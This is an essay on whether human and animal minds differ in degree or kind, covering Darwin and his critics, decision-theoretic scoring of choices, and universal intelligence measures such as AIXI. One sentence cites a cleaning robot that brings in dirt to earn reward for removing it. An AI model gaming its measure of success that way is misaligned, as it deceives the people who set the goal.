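# Whether Human and Animal Intelligence Differ in Degree or in Kind, and How Machines Compare

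## The question and what "degree" and "kind" can mean

Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how human intelligence relates to that of other animals. Some hold that people have more of something that apes, dogs and crows also have, while others hold that people have something no other animal has. The modern form of the dispute dates from 1871, when Charles Darwin applied his theory of evolution to the human mind, and psychologists were still arguing over his wording in the twenty-first century. Machines now belong in the comparison too, since some do work that until recently only people could do.

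### Darwin's claim and its Victorian opponents

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He reasoned that if human mental powers had a wholly different nature from those of other animals, nobody could believe that they had developed gradually, as his theory required. So he collected examples of love, memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason in animals, some rudimentary and some well developed. He also argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the one between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate species fill the wider gap.

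Darwin thought this difference in degree was immense. Just before the famous sentence, he imagined an ape giving a dispassionate account of itself. The ape could form an artful plan to plunder a garden, and could use stones to fight or to crack nuts. But it would admit that it could not even think of making a stone into a tool, much less solve a mathematical problem or follow a train of metaphysical reasoning. Darwin therefore granted that people do some things that apes cannot do at all, but he denied that these achievements need a faculty with no root in animal life. He suggested that if self-consciousness or abstraction turned out to be unique to humans, they might be by-products of other advanced faculties, which owe most of their growth to the long use of language.

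Many of Darwin's readers cared about the question because of its moral consequences. *Darwin on the Descent of Man* (1871), a review in the *Edinburgh Review*, warned that earnest people would give up trying to live nobly if their moral sense were only a developed instinct, the same in kind as an ant's or a bee's.

The zoologist St George Mivart gave a more careful reply in his review of *The Descent of Man* for the *Quarterly Review* of July 1871. He distinguished six kinds of action that the nervous system serves. He allowed animals four of them: reflex movement, sensation, the perception of objects, and association, by which perceptions combine into larger groups. The other two, which he reserved for people, are self-consciousness, in which a mind recognises its sensations as its own, and reason, in which it asks what they are and why they occur. By his test, two faculties differ in kind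 if a creature can have one in perfection without thereby having the other. He argued that instinct and reason differ in kind because ants and bees have instinct in perfection but, most people agree, no reason.

Mivart thought Darwin was wrong to infer from shared features that nothing fundamental separates human and animal minds. If an animal mind is *a* and a human mind is *a + x*, a long list of what *a* contains is no evidence about *x*. This is logically correct, and it means that many of Darwin's anecdotes do not support his conclusion. Mivart also cited Darwin's own observation that three natives of Tierra del Fuego who sailed with him on the *Beagle* closely resembled Englishmen in their mental faculties. If so, Mivart replied, all people share the essential powers, and the break falls between humanity as a whole and the animals.

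Mivart's test shows that reason is a separate faculty, but it leaves open whether any animal has some of it. Sight and hearing pass the test as well, since a creature can have perfect sight and be deaf. To settle the question, Mivart needed evidence about particular animals, and he and Darwin explained the same behaviour differently. In one of Darwin's cases, monkeys unfolded a paper packet and were stung by the wasp inside, and afterwards they held such packets to their ears before opening them. Darwin took this for reasoning. Mivart answered that the monkeys had come to associate the folded paper with noise and a stung finger, and that nobody should invoke a higher faculty where a lower one will explain the facts. That rule is sensible, but it settles the case only if association does explain the facts, and neither man had an experiment that could separate the two accounts.

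A generation later, the Jesuit and ant specialist Erich Wasmann tied the question to language. *Comparative Studies in the Psychology of Ants and of Higher Animals* (Wasmann, 1905) defines intelligence as the spiritual power of abstraction and treats learning by association as only instinct improved by experience. Wasmann argues that an animal capable of abstraction would show it outwardly, above all by inventing an arbitrary spoken or written language. Since animals have no language, he concludes that they have no intelligence. The claim that abstraction must show itself in language is doubtful, because a creature might grasp that two things are the same and have no means, or no occasion, to say so.

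Wasmann did make one demand that is still sound, that ants and higher vertebrates be held to the same critical standard. His contemporary Albrecht Bethe treated ants as reflex machines while taking the intelligence of higher animals for granted. Wasmann objected that a different nervous system is no reason, in advance, to interpret similar behaviour differently. The same standard applies to humans, though Wasmann did not take it that far. Anyone who explains a monkey's caution by association should ask how much human caution has the same explanation.

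### Agents, goals and information

The Victorians had no neutral vocabulary for comparing humans and animals, because the words "reason", "instinct" and "intelligence" already implied which creatures had them. Terms based on what a creature does are plainer.

An agent is an animal, person or machine that takes in information and acts on it. A goal is the result a judge uses to decide whether the agent's action succeeded, such as getting the grape under one of two cups. Information is what the agent has from its senses and memory. It excludes anything only the experimenter knows, so a chimpanzee that picks the wrong cup because a screen hid the grape has not shown a lack of intelligence.

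These three terms let us define intelligence functionally, as the ability to respond as well as possible to the information one has, whatever mechanism or experience lies behind the response. Mivart and Wasmann would have objected, because what mattered to them was what lies behind the response. Their objection is fair, since a measure of results cannot by itself show that two agents reach those results in the same way. But the definition does let us put a crow, a child and a computer on one scale without first deciding whether each of them thinks.

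Two terms for machines follow from it. Artificial general intelligence is a machine that performs about as well as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest.

### Four readings of "a difference in kind"

People who say that humans differ from animals in kind may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

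- **Absence.** One species has an ability and the other has none of it. A driver reads a road sign. The dog in the passenger seat sees the same marks and cannot read even a little.
- **Mechanism.** Both species get similar results by different means. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both answer 56 to seven times eight, and what goes on inside them has little in common.
- **Threshold.** Both have the same quantity, but one has enough of it to open tasks that stay closed to the other. A young pianist whose hand spans seven white keys cannot strike an octave, which takes eight. A year later the hand has grown slightly and a large part of the piano repertoire comes within reach.
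- **Range.** One can do a fixed list of things and the other has no fixed list. A toddler who has memorised the number words up to ten stops at ten. An older child who has grasped how to form the next number can go on for as long as patience lasts.

Each reading calls for different evidence. Absence is the hardest to establish, because an animal that fails a test may lack only the experience that would bring the ability out. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, raised this possibility about abstract thought and suggested that animals might get further if researchers gave them the experiences from which it develops in children. Claims about mechanism need experiments in which two mechanisms would lead to different behaviour. A threshold claim needs a measured quantity and a task that demands a known amount of it. Because lives are short and memories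 finite, no person ever does an unlimited number of things, so a claim of unlimited range is a claim about the rule a mind follows. An observer has to infer that rule from a finite sample of behaviour.

The same two species can differ in degree on one reading and in kind on another. On the absence reading, beavers and people differ only in degree as dam builders, because both can build dams and people build bigger ones. In *Ways of Nature*, the naturalist John Burroughs disputed a fellow writer's claim that a beaver reasons as a man does because it too looks over the ground before it builds. Burroughs replied that under the same conditions all beavers as a rule build the same kind of dam, while people build many kinds and make endless mistakes. If he was right, beavers and people differ in kind on the mechanism reading and probably on the range reading too. If the other writer was right about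 the beaver's deliberation, the difference in mechanism is one of degree, but the difference in range could still be one of kind.

The threshold reading reconciles some of the parties. A person can agree with Darwin that the underlying quantity grows smoothly and with Mivart that the achievements arrive in steps. A recent argument about human memory takes this form. The threshold reading also explains a claim that would be baffling if "degree" and "kind" were simple opposites. *Darwin's mistake*, by the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), argues that Darwin was wrong and that human and animal minds are discontinuous in their grasp of abstract relations, yet its abstract places the discontinuity "in the degree" to which different species approximate a certain kind of reasoning system.

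The size of a difference doesn't determine whether it is one of degree or kind. An enormous difference can be one of degree, like the difference in brightness between a candle and the sun, and a slight one can be a difference in kind. In his lecture slides, *why are we so odd?*, Penn sets Darwin's description of the gap as enormous beside the primatologist Frans de Waal's statement that he does not believe in a mental gap between humans and apes. Darwin and de Waal disagree there about how big the difference is.

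### Why common descent leaves the question open

Evolution may seem to settle the question in Darwin's favor. If humans and apes descend from the same ancestors through an unbroken line of parents and offspring, and no child differs much from its parents, there seems to be no point at which a difference in kind could have arisen.

Darwin's opponents were not persuaded by this, though some of them accepted evolution. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, wrote in 1889 that he fully supported Darwin on the descent of the human body from an ancestor shared with the apes. Arthur (2015), in *Human Evolution*, quotes the passage and notes that the two men could not have disagreed more about the mind. In *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871), Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley wrote that Wallace and Mivart both believed in evolution as firmly as Darwin did. Huxley also reported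 Mivart's opinion that a man differs more from an ape than an ape does from a piece of granite.

That opinion may be wrong, but descent alone does not refute it. The unbroken line between living apes and living people runs back to a common ancestor and forward again, over millions of years. Small changes along the way can add up to any difference, including the difference between having an ability and lacking it. For example, sparrows can fly and crocodiles cannot, even though they share an ancestor and each generation between that ancestor and the sparrow resembled the one before it.

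Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (an autapomorphy is a trait that sets one species apart from its relatives), argued that the real reason for the apparent discontinuity between humans and other animals is that every close relative of modern humans has died out. Darwin had explained breaks in the series of living things in much the same way, and Mivart complained that he was asking readers to take the missing forms on faith. The complaint is weaker now that palaeontologists have found many extinct relatives of humans, but bones and stone tools are poor evidence of thought. Extinction would leave a wide gap between living species even if every ability had grown gradually, but it does not show that every ability did. Some new ability may have first appeared in a species that is now extinct. Suddendorf accepted that psychologists should find out which traits humans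 share with other animals and which they do not, but he thought it premature to conclude that the differences all come down to one trait.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate*, tried to settle the debate by defining "continuity" formally. They separate two claims in Darwin. The first is that if animal and human cognitive powers are discontinuous, then the human mind did not evolve by mutation and natural selection. The second is that the powers are continuous. A critic can deny the second without accepting the first, as Penn and his co-authors do. Separating the claims is useful because people can then debate the psychological question without having to defend evolution. Bringsjord and colleagues also say that their definition settles the debate against Darwin, but this can persuade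 only people who accept that the definition captures what Darwin meant.

A toy example shows how much the answer depends on that choice. Suppose a researcher scores each species on one ability from 0 to 1, and counts the species as continuous if a path leads from any one to any other in steps no larger than 0.1. If living apes score 0.2 and humans 0.9, no path connects them. Including six extinct relatives that score 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.8 creates one, even though the abilities of apes and humans have not changed. The rule also treats a step from 0 to 0.1 like any other, though on the absence reading a difference in kind is the difference between having none of an ability and having some. A formal definition has to specify which species to include and whether a step from zero is special, which Darwin's sentence leaves open.

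### The order of the steps

A careful judge would compare performance before calling a difference one of kind. The judge would start with a single decision and ask what the goal was, what information the agent had, and how close it came to the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected success given that information. One decision is little evidence about a mind, so the judge needs many tasks and a defensible way to combine the results. A difference in scores can count as a difference between species only if both were given tasks suited to their senses, motives and training.

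If a gap survives all that, the judge picks one of the four readings and says in advance what result would count against it. An ordinary quantity such as memory may turn out to explain the gap. Some of the human advantage may also come from language and the discoveries of earlier generations rather than from the individual taking the test. Machines come afterwards, because a scale that misjudges apes is unlikely to judge computers any better. The claim that a far more capable machine might see people as people see their pets comes last, because it depends on an assumption about what such a machine would want, which no test score can supply.

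## How to score one decision against the best response to the information

A bird that flies to an empty feeder may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well and been unlucky. To tell which, a judge has to compare its choice with the best response, which is the action with the highest expected success at a stated goal, given the information the agent has when it chooses. An action's expected success is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is given that information.

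### The rational agent

The best response is an old idea in decision theory. Russell and Norvig (1995) base their account of machine design on it in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their ideal rational agent always takes the action that it can expect to score highest on some measure of success, given everything it has perceived so far, what it already knows about its surroundings, and the actions open to it.

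An agent can be rational in this sense without knowing everything. Russell and Norvig imagine a man on the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off an airliner then crushes him. He still made the best response, because nothing he could perceive indicated that the door was falling. A device that detected falling doors would have made him more successful but no more rational. Similarly, someone who runs across a motorway blindfolded has chosen badly even if they arrive unhurt.

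Avoidable ignorance is no excuse under this standard. A man who steps into a busy road without looking has decided badly even if he never saw the truck, because he could have looked first, and looking would have raised his expected success. Whether to gather information is therefore also a decision, and a judge can score it like any other.

The best response doesn't require conscious thought either. In *Intelligences and Brains*, Delius and Delius describe an experiment in which students learned by trial and error which stimulus won in each of four overlapping pairs: A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. The students then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. About two thirds did well. Questionnaires showed that only about half of these successful students had noticed the logical structure of the task, and they did no better than the successful students who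 had not.

### Two feeders and a light

Suppose that on every trial an experimenter tosses a coin to pick one of two feeders, puts 10 seeds in it and leaves the other empty. A red light then comes on above one of the feeders, which is the full one on 80% of trials. A bird has had long enough to learn this. It can visit one feeder per trial, and its goal is to get seeds.

A bird that picks at random gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 seeds on average. Following the light brings an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 seeds, and going to the unlit feeder brings 0.2 × 10 = 2. The best response is to follow the light every time.

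Now suppose the bird follows the light on only 80% of trials, matching the light's reliability, and visits the unlit feeder on the other 20%. Each visit to the unlit feeder yields an expected 2 seeds instead of 8, so the bird averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 seeds per trial.

The normalised score expresses this result as a share of the possible gain over chance:

normalised score = (agent's expected result − chance result) ÷ (best possible expected result − chance result)

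For this bird, the score is (6.8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 5) = 0.6. A bird that always follows the light scores 1, and a bird that picks at random scores 0. One that always goes to the unlit feeder scores −1, and it could not do that badly without using the light. The score would be the same if the feeder held 100 seeds instead of 10, so a judge can put seeds, seconds and exam marks on the same scale.

On a single trial, the bird either follows the light and scores 1 or goes against it and scores −1. The 0.6 is an average over many trials, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1). The judge scores the choice the same way whether or not the bird finds seeds. A bird that always follows the light still scores 1 on the one trial in five where it finds nothing.

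The behavior of the bird with 0.6 is very common. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), people and other animals who choose repeatedly between two uncertain rewards usually pick each option about as often as it gives a reward, instead of settling on the better one. Psychologists call this probability matching.

### What more information is worth

The red light is worth 3 seeds a trial to the bird, the difference between 8 and 5. A light that was never wrong would be worth 5 seeds a trial.

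Suppose the experimenter adds a green light that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the red light's. Both lights are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They disagree on the remaining 32%. When they agree, the bird should follow them, and it will find the seeds 64 times out of 68, or about 94% of the time. When they disagree, the evidence cancels out and either feeder gives an expected 5 seeds. The bird therefore averages 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 5 = 8 seeds per trial, the same as with the red light alone.

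The green light makes the bird more certain on some trials and less certain on others, but following the red light is always the best choice. Information can raise the expected result only if it can change what the agent does.

The green light's value therefore depends on the other actions available. Suppose there is also a bush that always yields 6 seeds. If the bird sees only the red light, it should ignore the bush, because following the light yields 8 seeds on average. If it sees both lights, it should go to the bush whenever they disagree, which raises its average to 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 6 = 8.32. The green light now adds about a third of a seed to the average, though it is no more reliable than before.

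The experimenter now removes the bush again and adds a blue light, which is independent of the others and also right 80% of the time. The bird should now go with the majority. All three lights are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of trials, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of trials, so the best result is 8.96 seeds. Adding the green light alone did not improve the best result, but adding the green and blue lights together improves it by 0.96 seeds.

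A bird that still follows only the red light earns 8 seeds, as before, but its normalised score drops from 1 to (8 − 5) ÷ (8.96 − 5) = 0.76. That score is fair if the bird can see all three lights. If it cannot pick out the green and blue ones, 8.96 is the wrong maximum and its score should still be 1. A judge who is mistaken about what an animal perceives will score it wrongly even if the arithmetic is correct.

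Looking also takes time. Suppose the bird loses *k* seeds' worth of feeding for each extra light it checks. Always checking both loses 2*k* and gains 0.96 seeds, so it is worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.48. The bird can do better by checking the green light first and looking at the blue one only if green and red disagree, because two lights that agree already settle the majority. This still earns 8.96 seeds, but the bird needs the blue light on only 32% of trials. The average loss falls to 1.32*k*, so looking is worthwhile until *k* reaches about 0.73.

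A bird that plans only one look ahead would never find this routine, because the green light is worth nothing by itself. People may have a similar weakness. Lieder and Griffiths describe a proposal by the economists Gabaix and Laibson that people choose each step of their thinking by its immediate benefit and cost, because planning several steps of thought takes too much work. Gabaix and his colleagues found that this model correctly predicted people's less-than-optimal searches for information in a simple choice task.

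### Limits on time and memory

So far, the example has assumed that the bird's calculations take no time. Real agents need time to compute which action to choose, and Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this makes perfect rationality impossible in any nontrivial environment. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will pick the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on the clock.

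They propose a standard called bounded optimality. Of all the programs a particular machine can run, the bounded-optimal program has the highest expected success across the situations the machine will meet, taking into account any delay while it computes. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run.

Their example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A very accurate reading procedure is useless if it is slow enough to jam the machine. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second lowers the score by the same amount, it is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. For the feeders, this second rule means comparing 8 seeds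 for following the red light with 8.96 − 2*k* for always checking all three lights. When *k* is 0.3, checking all three is better, with a score of 8.36. When *k* is 0.8, it scores 7.36, and checking the blue light only when the other two disagree scores about 7.90, so the bird does best to follow the red light and ignore the other two.

Resource-rational analysis applies the same idea to people. Lieder (2020) describes it as redefining human rationality, so that people are rational if their ways of thinking make the best possible use of limited time and limited brains. Formally, Lieder and Griffiths look for the mental strategy, among those a brain can carry out, whose result has the highest expected value after a deduction for the time and effort the strategy is expected to use. They suppose that people already have most of the good shortcuts from evolution, childhood and experience, and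 apply them instead of solving this problem for each decision.

Probability matching can make sense when thinking takes time. Suppose the bird decides by recalling one past trial at random, and follows the light if the light was right on that trial. Since the light was right on 80% of past trials, the bird follows it 80% of the time and earns 6.8 seeds a trial. If the bird recalled three trials and went with the majority, it would follow the light on 89.6% of trials and earn about 7.38 seeds. But suppose a visit takes ten seconds and each recollection adds one. A single recollection then earns 6.8 seeds in 11 seconds, or 0.62 a second, and three earn 7.38 in 13 seconds, or 0.57 a second. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) conclude more generally in *One and Done* that when thinking takes time, many quick decisions based on very few samples can be the best strategy over a long period.

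This doesn't fully defend the bird, though, because a bird with the plain rule "go to the light" would not need to recall anything and would earn 8 seeds every ten seconds, which beats both. Matching is the best use of a limited mind only if that mind cannot find or store the simpler rule. Lieder and Griffiths point to studies in which people shifted from matching towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased. This could be because people think harder when the reward justifies the effort, but also because they were bored when the pay was low.

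Vul and colleagues also show how a group's average can mislead a judge about individual decisions. In one study they discuss, participants predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the ideal prediction from real baking times, but most individual guesses were not. They were scattered, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

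People do fairly well by the bounded standard, at least in some laboratory tasks. Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, though it matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In another kind of task, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for both speed and accuracy. They collected too much evidence before deciding, although critics of human judgement often say that people decide too hastily.

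Such results call for caution because, when a resource-rational model predicts behaviour badly, the method allows the researcher to revise the assumed limits and try again. With enough freedom to revise, the researcher can find limits that make almost any behaviour optimal. Lieder and Griffiths offer their framework as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people. Anyone who uses it to judge people should measure the limits separately, before looking at the behaviour those limits are supposed to explain.

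Relying on the bounded standard can also hide the differences that a comparison between species is meant to find. Suppose a bird can keep only one light in mind while a person can count three. The bird scores 0.76 against the information and 1 against its own limits. The person scores 1 on both. A judge who used only the bounded standard would call them equally intelligent. The score against the information should come first, and the limits can then help explain why an agent fell short.

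### Thermostats, instincts and look-up tables

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. There may be no better response to its one temperature reading, so it scores 1. If intelligence is the ability to respond as well as possible to one's information, the thermostat seems to be highly intelligent.

Some writers accept a version of this conclusion. Russell and Norvig treat a clock as a very simple agent that perceives nothing and nearly always does the right thing. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, defines intelligence as resolving uncertainty to produce a result or goal, and finds a bare minimum of it even in ordinary physical systems. The functional definition doesn't require going that far, because a perfect score on one decision measures performance only on that decision. The thermostat has one kind of reading and two possible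 actions, and it can do nothing with a feeder or a chessboard. To reflect that limit, a judge has to combine many tasks into one measure.

Instinct is a harder case because instinctive behaviour can be elaborate. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its behaviour works well as long as it still has the ball, but the beetle does not notice when that assumption fails.

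The feeders allow a similar test. A bird that hatched with an urge to fly towards red lights would score 1 from its first day. If the experimenter then rewired the apparatus so that the red light marked the empty feeder on 80% of trials, the bird would keep flying to the red light and earn 2 seeds a trial.

A bird that learns should switch, though not immediately. Each time the light is wrong, the odds that someone has rewired it quadruple, because a wrong light is four times as likely after rewiring (80%) as before it (20%). If the bird's earlier experience puts the odds of rewiring at 1 to 1,000, five wrong lights in a row push them just past even, since 4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024. Until then, the bird's best response is to keep following the light, even though it keeps being wrong. The best response depends on everything the agent has seen, so a fixed reaction to the latest signal can match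 it perfectly for years and then fail completely.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more radical objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table, which its programmers have filled with sensible answers to everything anyone might type. The machine answers as well as an intelligent person would, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence.

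No such table could exist in practice. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess alone would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, a number with 155 digits and far more than the atoms in the observable universe. In the feeder example, a table for three lights needs only 8 rows, but one for thirty lights needs more than a billion, while the rule "go with the majority" stays the same length. Any agent of ordinary size that responds well to many different new situations must therefore do something other than look up whole answers.

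This reply doesn't refute Block, because his claim was about what is possible in principle. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, no score based on behaviour can separate them, and they are equally intelligent under the functional definition. One can soften this conclusion by attributing the intelligence to the programmers. Russell and Norvig do this for a clock whose maker knew that its owner would travel to Australia and built in the right adjustment. The intelligence there seems to be the maker's. But evolution supplied much of every animal's behaviour in advance, and few people would conclude from this that animals have no intelligence. Someone who feels strongly that Block's machine is stupid should conclude that the functional definition leaves out the mechanism, which they care about.

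### Whose goal the judge should use

The score also depends on the goal. Suppose the bush with its guaranteed 6 seeds is back beside the feeders, only the red light is working, and the bird has time for one more visit before a cold night. If the goal is to maximize expected seeds, the bird should follow the light and expect 8. If the goal is to survive until morning and that takes at least 5 seeds, the bird should choose the bush, which guarantees survival, while following the light gives it an 80% chance. Flying to the bush therefore loses 2 expected seeds under the first goal but is the best response under the second.

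Natural selection shaped hunger, so satisfying it usually helps an animal survive, but not always. An agent's own aims can also conflict with leaving more descendants, which is what biologists mean when they speak loosely of natural selection's goal. A couple who use contraception succeed by their own standard but fail if judged by how many descendants they leave. Similarly, Lieder and Griffiths note that some apparent errors in human reasoning make sense once researchers realise that the participants were pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter had in mind.

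Russell and Norvig argue that an outside observer should set the measure of success, because some agents cannot report how satisfied they are, and people are prone to deciding after a failure that they never wanted the thing anyway. Russell and Norvig admit that the observer can also choose a bad measure. For example, a cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it removes might bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up.

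Researchers should state the goal before the test and report the score as a measure of performance on that goal. Otherwise, one could excuse any mistake by inventing a purpose for it afterwards, such as claiming that a bird that visited the unlit feeder was looking for variety. The goal should also be something the animal will work for, since a low score from an animal that does not want seeds shows only its lack of interest. The score does not measure whether a goal is worth having, so a skilful poisoner may score very well.

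### Skill and the capacity to learn

The computer scientist Pei Wang would object that all these scores measure the wrong thing. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he treats intelligence as the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He distinguishes this general ability to acquire skills from the skills themselves, each of which solves only a particular kind of problem. In his view, many AI programs have had plenty of skill but hardly any intelligence. He thinks researchers who study animal behaviour make the same distinction when they separate what an individual learns from what its species inherits, however complicated the inherited behaviour is.

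His best argument is that if people ever met aliens, they could hardly expect the aliens to share human abilities, so testing them on imitating human conversation would be ridiculous. The aliens' ability to adapt to an environment that was new to them would matter instead.

Wang has a point about the feeders. Two birds that always follow the light both score 1, even if one took 10 trials to learn the rule and the other took 60. But a judge can count the learning as part of the task. Suppose each bird picks at random until it discovers the rule and follows the light from then on. Over 100 trials, the quick bird earns 10 × 5 + 90 × 8 = 770 seeds, and the slow one earns 60 × 5 + 40 × 8 = 620. Random picking earns 500 and following the light throughout earns 800, so the birds score 0.9 and 0.4. Strictly, 800 is too high a ceiling, because no bird could know at the start what the light meant.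 A careful judge would work out the best result possible for a bird that starts without knowing the rule.

With this way of counting, the functional definition covers most of what Wang cares about, provided that the tasks are new to the agent and scoring starts at the first trial. He would still disagree about an agent that starts with excellent skills and learns nothing further. It is intelligent by the functional definition wherever those skills produce good responses, but Wang would call it merely skilled. A judge can give both sides the figure they want by reporting scores on familiar and new tasks separately.

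## How to combine many tasks into one measure of intelligence

*Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Success at one task is therefore not enough. Legg and Hutter use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If someone had changed the rules of chess the next day, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

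A person who plays chess well usually reasons and plans well elsewhere too, but a machine that plays chess well may not. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) recalls that in the 1970s many people expected a champion chess program to need planning, learning and most of the rest of human thought. People do use those abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without them by searching through possible moves, and its makers learned little that applied beyond similar board games.

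Once a comparison covers many tasks, somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter put everything into one sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that signals how well the agent is doing, much as a treat does for a dog, so the agent doesn't need to understand language. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V runs from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. If the game lasts one round and a correct guess earns a reward of 1, V is 0.5 for an agent that guesses one head and 0.25 for an agent that guesses two.

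The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and each environment μ gets a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

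Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Their measure gives simple environments the most weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

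*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give success in simpler environments more weight when defining intelligence. One reason for doubt is that the razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that we should weight success the same way. For example, a rainforest takes a far longer program to describe than a pair of buttons, so a monkey's success in the rainforest would count for less, even though its life depends on it.

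The formula gives sensible rankings for simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better in almost every environment. But it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from what it did last time, because the table leaves out the agent's previous action. An agent with a longer table that includes this action succeeds there too, and ranks higher. Both of the agents with tables outrank Deep Blue, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that a person's score might not be very high compared with some learning programs.

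### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. It starts with every program that could describe its environment and gives shorter ones more weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that no longer fit what it has seen. It then uses the remaining programs to predict the results of every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI therefore acts as well as possible for an agent that starts out knowing only that simpler environments are more likely.

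No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K. Suppose a researcher finds a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To show that K is 50, she has to rule out every shorter program. She can run them all, but some will still be running a year later, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. At best, a computer can produce estimates of K that fall over time and eventually reach the true value, but nobody will know when they have reached it. Nobody can compute Υ exactly either, since its weights also depend on K. Even someone who knew K could not finish AIXI's search of all possible futures in a practical amount of time.

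Legg and Hutter think a definition can be good even if testers can only approximate it. A tester could generate environments at random and replace K with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, already does this for letter puzzles. The sequence "a, d, g, j", whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", whose next letter is g, has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two sequences, one of which runs backwards through the alphabet.

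### How the weights decide the ranking

Three made-up environments are enough to show what the weights do.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's success | Agent B's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so B is more intelligent by this measure. If the second environment took 3 bits to describe instead of 2, its weight would drop to 1/8. A would then score 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.50, and B would score 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45, so A would lead even though both agents behave as before.

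A change like this can come from the choice of programming language. A language with a built-in command for sorting can describe a sorting task in fewer bits than a language without one. K therefore depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. Even 10 extra bits, which hardly matter when K is a million bits, can change a task's weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example a single bit reversed the ranking.

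Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can give AIXI a score close to 0. They used an environment that gives no further reward to an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and the maximum reward to any other agent. On a reference machine that describes this environment very briefly, the environment carries nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent with a different first action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

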